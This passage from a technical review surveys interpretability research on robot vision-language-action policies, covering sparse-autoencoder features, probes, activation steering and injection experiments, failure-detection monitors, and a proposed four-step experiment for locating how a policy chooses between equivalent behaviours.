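Each u is a direction of length 1, which researchers call a feature, and each α is zero or positive and measures how active that feature is. In the version that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, training minimises

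(squared error of the rebuilt activation) + λ · (α₁ + α₂ + …)

The second term favours explanations that use few features. Suppose an activation is (2, 2) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two directions together can rebuild the activation with strengths of 2 and 2, totalling 4. The third can do it alone with a strength of 2.83, so training favours it.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare different kinds of robot model, because probes alone do not provide a reusable set of features.

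To name the features, Ahmed and colleagues fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". They accepted a name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active in new episodes and the feature also detected enough of the concept's occurrences. In OpenVLA, a model that outputs actions as tokens, features passed this test for both states and upcoming actions, even on a task that the autoencoder had not been trained on. No single unit or random direction passed it.

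Researchers disagree about how general such features are. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general and the rest as memorised from a few episodes or scenes. Ahmed's group attributes the low share of general features to the fact that the earlier study averaged the model's vectors for each observation (one for each image patch, word or future action) before training its autoencoder.

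Averaging can discard information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues replaced the activations of π0.5 with an autoencoder's reconstructions while the robot worked. The policy succeeded in 81% of trials when the autoencoder treated each vector separately, but in only 3% when it averaged them, even though the averaged reconstructions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the autoencoder's training data. For SmolVLA, averaging made almost no difference (66% against 67%), so the right method depends on the model.

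Removing a feature is not a conclusive test either. When Grant and colleagues removed single features associated with a concept, 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs showed no effect, depending on the model. They think several features often carry the same concept. If removing a "left hand" feature changed nothing, the network might still be using other features to choose the hand.

### Changing speed, direction and success

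Activation steering means changing a network's activations while it runs. An engineer can add a direction, hold a feature at a fixed value or inject activations from another run. If the behaviour changes as predicted, and random changes of the same size don't have that effect, that is good evidence that the network uses what the engineer changed to produce the behaviour. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the results depend heavily on the layer, the strength of the steering and the model, and that steering can accidentally activate a related feature.

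Most steering experiments on robots have changed how the robot moves or how often it succeeds, rather than which of two equally good methods it uses. In an early example, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for units linked to words such as "slow" and "up". Each unit in certain layers adds a fixed vector to the activation, and that vector makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely. They grouped units with related words and held each group at a fixed value.

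In tests of OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks, the robot's hand moved 27.73% further with the "fast" units active than with the "slow" ones, averaged across comparisons. The standardised effect ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting the difference was negligible and in the wrong direction.

Häon and colleagues ran π0-FAST on a real UR5 arm after fine-tuning it on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin at various heights to a basket. Activating the "low" units produced the lowest paths over ten runs and worked better than adding "low" to the instruction. Activating the "high" units had little effect, perhaps because the policy already carried the penguin high.

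Carrying the penguin low and carrying it high are functionally equivalent if both get it to the basket, so this experiment comes closer than the speed experiment to testing a choice between behaviours. However, height varies continuously, and the comparison measured height rather than success. In the speed test on the real arm, the "slow" units reduced the commanded movements, but the robot executed only the unmodified policy's commands, so the test doesn't show how the robot would have behaved if it had followed the slower commands throughout.

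Ahmed and colleagues changed the direction of movement by holding one named feature of OpenVLA at a high value. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features and random directions had little effect.

With π0.5, the same intervention moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Intervening on the feature that was active when the arm was about to move in the +x direction lowered the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. With random features, the share was 48%. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with directions from supervised probes, so they attribute it to how π0.5 represents its decisions rather than to a mislabelled feature. An engineer who found a "left hand" feature would therefore have to test whether raising its value makes the robot use its left hand.

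The study mainly aimed to detect failures. On π0.5 in simulation, a monitor that used only named features caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. The named features were much less reliable for explaining failures. A language model given the record of active features identified the correct failure type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

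### Steering towards success

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered π0.5 using a similar distinction between success and failure. For each task, they recorded up to ten successful and ten failed attempts and trained linear classifiers to distinguish the two groups by their activations. They then added the classifiers' weight vectors to the activations of the part of the model that generates actions.

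| Tasks | Policy | Success without steering | Success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 simulated tasks with changed scenes or layouts | π0.5 | 44.4% | 66.2% |
| Removing a memory module, real robot | π0.5 | 12 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Pulling out a USB connector, real robot | π0.5 | 6 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Eight simulated tasks | Cosmos Policy, built on a video model | 35.4% | 55.4% |

Steering in a random direction left π0.5 at 44.0% on the simulated tasks, so the learned directions mattered. Lei and colleagues found by trial whether to add or subtract each vector. Twelve of the 15 tasks improved. In five of those 12, and in both real-robot tasks, the successful intervention moved the activation towards the side that the classifier associated with failure. The researchers caution that a direction that separates two groups of activations may not be the one that causes the difference.

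In some tasks, steering changed which object the robot picked up. After the researchers swapped the positions of objects in one scene, the robot often took butter instead of alphabet soup. Steering raised its success from 39.3% to 90.0%. Because only the soup was correct, this was not a choice between equivalent behaviours. The steering vector also did not seem to represent "soup" in general. In another scene, where the robot confused soup with salad dressing, the same vector reduced success to 46%.

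Steering for success could still change the behaviour mode without anyone noticing. If the corridor robot that goes left 30% of the time succeeds in 90% of its attempts on the left but only 50% on the right, about 92% of its failures and 56% of its successes will be on the right. A classifier trained to predict failure could therefore learn to recognise the side instead. Steering might then make the robot go left more often, and the success rate alone would not show why it had improved.

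### Changing what the robot chooses to do

Grant and colleagues made a much larger change. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then injected them at every step while the robot was in a different scene with a different instruction. In π0.5, they replaced the activations for all 50 future actions in two late layers of the part that generates actions.

The effect was measured by checking whether the resulting actions were closer to those of the recorded task or the requested one, excluding near ties.

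| Model | Closer to the recorded task | Success at the requested task |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0% |

The near ties matter for some models, making up 60% of steps for X-VLA but only 0.3% for π0.5. With ties included, the figures for the top three models range from 52.8% to 99.6%. GR00T's figure drops from 57.0% to 6.7% if the comparison uses hand speed instead of the commanded actions.

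The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. When they injected activations from a block-stacking task while asking the robot to put a toy in a bowl, it went for the blocks in all 26 trials. With the tasks swapped, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. The robot did the wrong task in none of 49 trials without injection, and in one of 48 with random changes of the same size to the activations. The physical tests reused the starting noise from the recording, which could have added to the effect. The simulated tests did not reuse it, so the noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

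The injected activations carried more than a choice of object. When the researchers moved the recorded object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, even when nothing was there. Injecting activations from a left-handed grasp into a run in which the robot would have used its right hand might well make it switch hands. But because the injection would replace the whole movement, the switch would not show whether any part of the network represented "left hand" separately.

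There is better evidence that a goal can be separated from a movement. Grant and colleagues removed the instruction and instead edited the activations in the part of the network that processes images and language. This restored the intended goal in four of the five models, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. Results from SmolVLA fit the same separation. Injecting activations into the part that generates actions made the model follow the recorded task in 78.6% of comparisons. Injecting them into the part that processes images and language did so in only 25.6%, and mostly left the robot stalled.

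Two other experiments come closer to a choice between equivalent behaviours. Grant and colleagues describe one in which Swann and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features to change which object π0.5 picked up on a real robot when its instruction was empty. No object is wrong without an instruction, but picking up a cup and picking up a spoon have different results, so they are equivalent only if the task is to pick up any object.

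The other is the work of Buurmeijer and colleagues, who name the type of grasp among the features an engineer might read or control. The linear probes they trained on OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 generally recovered the robot's state better than its actions. They then used the smallest-change formula above to steer π0.5 in simulation and on a real arm. They report that the robot kept to the requested limits more often while still doing its task, with about 1% more computing time. Grant and colleagues, summarising this work, say that the method changed both the grasp and the chosen object.

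If changing the policy's activations changes the grasp and the task still succeeds, an engineer can influence the choice between equivalent behaviours. To show how the policy makes that choice without intervention, researchers also have to rule out cues in the scene and find the choice before the robot starts to move.

### An experiment that would find the selection mechanism

Such an experiment could have four steps:

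1. Keep the scene, the instruction and the starting pose the same. Run a policy that still uses two behaviour modes from this start, and vary only its starting noise.
2. Record the activations while the policy computes its first actions, before any joint moves. Train a probe on some runs and check that it predicts the mode in others.
3. Repeat runs with the same observation and noise, but change the activations so that the probe predicts the other mode. Check that the robot switches in both directions, and that random changes of the same size do not make it switch.
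4. Compare the success of the switched runs with that of ordinary runs in the same mode.

The first step rules out many existing policies. The Push-T policies that Zhang and colleagues trained with the usual method nearly always pushed the block the same way, so a probe could score well by always giving the same answer. Their policies with matched noise would be more suitable.

The second step depends on which part of the network the engineer probes. In π0.5, one part processes the images, the instruction and the robot's state, and the starting noise enters only the part that generates actions. If the scene is identical and the noise determines the side, the first part computes the same activations whichever side the robot will take. No probe there can predict the side until the robot has started to move and its observations differ. The probes that Buurmeijer and colleagues define use activations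 of this kind. They also note that the eventual grasp may not be distinguishable early in an episode.

The part that generates actions is therefore the better place to look. The starting noise already predicts the side, as it does in the corridor. The experiment would have to find the layer and stage of the computation at which this noise turns into a left or right movement, then change the movement without changing the noise.

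The intervention in the third step has to come early enough because, as Buurmeijer and colleagues note, it cannot undo a choice that the robot has already carried out. It may also have to last for more than one chunk of actions, because the policy draws new noise for the next chunk and could switch back.

The fourth step should compare the robot's success after the switch with its usual success in the mode it switched to. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time on the left and 50% on the right, a clean switch from right to left should raise its success to about 90%. If its success rose only to 70%, the intervention probably disturbed something besides the choice. The test also needs more trials than most robot studies run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 95% to 85%, an engineer would need about 140 runs of each kind.

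Published studies cover parts of this experiment, but none appears to have carried out all four steps for two equally good behaviours. Jung and Park made a humanoid switch hands by changing its joint angles, not its activations. Ma and colleagues selected modes through the starting noise without examining what happened inside the network. Ahmed and colleagues could read that a gripper was about to close and could change the direction an arm moved, but neither is a choice between two ways of doing a task. Buurmeijer and colleagues came closest, because they combined reading and steering and considered whether the task still succeeded.

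The network might also contain no separate choice for the experiment to change. In the two-weight policy, the action follows directly from the sensor readings, and neither weight stands for a hand or a side. A large network could likewise compute a left-handed movement in one situation and a right-handed one in another without representing the hand separately. An engineer might then be able to change which hand the robot uses only by replacing most of the movement, as Grant and colleagues did, or by changing the noise or the starting pose.
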